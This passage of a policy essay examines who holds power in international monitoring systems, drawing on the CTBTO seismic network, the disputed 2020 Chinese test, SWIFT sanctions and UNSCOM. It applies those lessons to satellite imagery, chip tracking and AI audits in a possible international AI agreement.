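The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires the treaty's seismic stations to send their data to a center in Vienna. Local institutions run the stations, according to Boğaziçi University's *CTBTO*. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* reports that over 30 gigabytes of data travel each day from the stations to Vienna and from Vienna to member states. The center processes the signals, but the treaty leaves members to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A member that doubts the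 center's analysis can analyze the same data itself.

Members pay for the network through annual dues. In August 2026 the EU expressed concern about a frozen budget and urged countries to pay what they owed (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by July 26 China had paid only part of its dues for the year and the United States had not paid in full. The Hudson Institute, a critic of US support for the network, complains that the Pentagon also spends millions of dollars a year maintaining the American stations.

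The organization does not withhold data from countries that fall behind on their dues. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States, which owed money, would keep receiving data from the stations, although no Americans could work at the organization until the country paid. A large country can therefore weaken the network by not paying and still receive its data.

The network detects large explosions very well. According to Inter Press Service, 94 of its seismic stations recorded North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, and members received an alert more than an hour before North Korea announced the test. Because so many stations recorded the explosion, no host country could have hidden it by switching off its own station.

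Small events are harder to identify. On February 6, 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO said that both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can reliably identify an explosion, and that the data alone could not establish their cause.

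Other experts could check the U.S. accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR independently found a small signal from the area around China's former test site. The signal looked somewhat like an explosion, but NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test in satellite images.

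Both governments had reasons to claim more certainty than this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the CTBTO's first statement that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test. But that does not rule out a very small or muffled test. The United States alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to a 2012 report cited by Liang, this could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test could then look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

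The shared data did not settle the dispute, but they let other countries see for themselves that the evidence was inconclusive. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which might have settled the dispute, but members can't use them until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more countries, including the United States and China, to ratify it.

### Four tests of who holds power

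These cases suggest four questions about any monitoring system: who can see the raw data, who can alter the data or the equipment, who can withhold the data, and who can punish others through the system. UNSCOM saw only the intercepts that Washington considered relevant, whereas test-ban members can reanalyze the original signals. The technicians in Iraq could reportedly hide antennas because nobody else examined their work. A country can switch off its own seismic station but not its neighbors' stations. SWIFT can punish a bank by disconnecting it, while the CTBTO has no comparable way to punish a country that tests a bomb.

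The table applies the tests to commercial satellite images, to the tracking of American chips and to company-approved audits like METR's.

| System | See the raw data | Alter it | Withhold it | Punish through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | The operator, and customers who buy the images | The operator, or anyone who passes an image on | The operator, often at its government's request | A government that controls a user's access |
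| Chips | The owner, and whoever runs the tracking service | The designer, or someone who extracts a chip's key | The owner, by disconnecting the chip, or the tracking service | Export regulators, and anyone who can disable the chip |
| Audits | The company, and the auditor if the company agrees | The company, which supplies the records | The company, by refusing access or redacting | Nobody directly, unless a government acts on the findings |

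A party that could do all four things would be close to a central ruler, because the others could neither check its accusations nor avoid its penalties. With satellites and chips, American suppliers and the government that regulates them hold much of the power. Audits have the opposite problem, because the audited company controls most of the evidence. This doesn't threaten other companies' freedom, but it may leave violations unpunished.

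States might therefore want to take some control away from the party being monitored without giving it all to the monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes putting small verification devices in data centers and analyzing the sensitive records in a separate data center that all sides have inspected. No side could then easily alter the analysis, though the country hosting the separate center could still cut its power or seize it.

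### What each safeguard costs

Data is harder to withhold when many sensors are under separate control. Suppose 50 seismic stations each have a 10 percent chance of recording a faint explosion, and analysts need at least three recordings to locate it. They will locate it about 89 percent of the time. That rate falls only to 88 percent if one country switches off its station, but to 59 percent if an alliance switches off the 20 stations it hosts. Adding sensors therefore helps much less if countries allied with each other control them, and more sensors cost more to build and run. They also do little for very faint events that only one station can record well, as in the Chinese case.

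Opening the data to all members makes the data harder to misrepresent. The test-ban network can share its data fairly safely because an earthquake recording reveals few secrets, but a continuous record from an AI data center could reveal what a company is developing. Members might have to settle for answers from code that both sides have inspected, which protects secrets but makes errors harder for members to find. Countries also need experts to use open data. A country with no seismologists may receive the same files as Norway and still have to trust someone else's reading of them.

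Recourse protects a party from false accusations, though it is often weak in arms control treaties and can be very slow. The EU froze the assets of Bank Mellat, one of Iran's large banks, in July 2010. An EU court annulled the decision in January 2013 because the evidence was inadequate, but the case continued until the EU lost its appeal in February 2016, after the nuclear deal had already lifted the sanctions. The right to a hearing did little good during most of the years when the bank needed it. A faster process would help, but suspending every penalty during an appeal would let guilty parties delay punishment.

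Challenging a finding can also require the accuser to reveal secret sources. During the inspections of Iraq, UNSCOM officials visited the NSA and had a chance to see what Washington had left out, but only because Washington agreed. A treaty could give an independent panel the right to see the original data whenever a party contests a finding. The panel's members would need security clearances, and rival governments would have to trust them.

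The ability to leave a treaty lets a party refuse to accept abuse. But leaving also ends the monitoring, and the other members may reasonably suspect that the party wants to cheat. Iraq, for example, remained under sanctions after it shut the inspectors out. As with foreign chips, leaving is also easiest for the strongest countries.

A shared signing key, like the ones that could control a remote switch, addresses only the fourth test. It divides the decision to punish among the key holders but gives them no way to check the evidence they receive. If they all rely on one member's sensors, that member can still mislead them into approving a penalty.

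### Whether abuse drives users away

The owner of a hub may not be able to abuse it for long, because users could build a substitute. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected imbalances in global networks to shrink over time as new connections formed. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last longer, but they accept that using one against others encourages them to leave or build rivals. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, President Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

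Substitutes do appear, but they take time.

| What prompted it | Substitute | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of depending on Citibank's system, early 1970s | SWIFT | Four years from founding to first message, and over 20 to handle nearly all major institutions |
| Reports of spying through UNSCOM, January 1999 | UNMOVIC | 11 months to create, and almost four years to begin inspections |
| US ban on supplying the Chinese company ZTE, 2018 | Chinese chips | About seven years until China reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips |
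| Renewed US sanctions on Iran, 2018 | INSTEX, a European payment channel | Closed in 2023 after one completed transaction |

These cases are few and hard to compare. China was already trying to build its own chip industry, for example, and UNMOVIC depended on Iraq's consent. But none of them suggests that users can replace an important system within months. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, but few foreign banks had joined by March 2022, when the EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT over the invasion of Ukraine.

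A country may be able to build a messaging system to rival SWIFT in a few years, but getting thousands of foreign banks to use it is often harder. Suppose SWIFT is worth 100 a year to a bank, a rival network is worth 10 because it reaches few other banks, and being cut off from SWIFT would cost 1,000. The bank should switch only if it sees more than a 9 percent chance each year of being cut off. Most banks face far less risk than that, so they stay, which keeps the rival network small. AI might make it much faster to write the software without changing the banks' incentive to stay.

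US allies are better placed than US adversaries to break the pattern. Farrell and Newman think rapid change would most likely come from European countries, which control some important hubs or could credibly build their own. INSTEX, which France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up in 2019 for trade with Iran, shows how hard it is even for rich countries to build an alternative. Most European companies had little use for it because they had more to lose in the United States than to gain in Iran.

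Satellite images may be easier to replace than chips, since a buyer of images needs only another seller, while a new chip supplier needs advanced factories as well as customers. Germany awarded its contract for dedicated satellite capacity just five months after Planet's indefinite hold, although it chose a Planet subsidiary.

The faster users can leave, the more the threat of losing them deters abuse. Suppose the owner of a hub gains 10 a year from running it fairly, or 30 a year from abusing it until everyone has left, and values each year at 0.9 times the one before. Running it fairly is worth 100 in total. Abuse is worth only 57 if users take two years to leave, but about 157 if they take seven. In this example, abuse is worth more than running the hub fairly whenever leaving takes four years or more.

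An owner that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage within a few years has even less reason to care about losing users later. The threat of losing users might still restrain an owner that expects to need other countries' cooperation for decades. Members of an AI agreement could strengthen this threat by paying for a second supplier before anyone abuses the first, so that they could switch within months. They would have to keep paying for capacity they might never use, and the second supplier would protect them only if it did not answer to the same government as the first.
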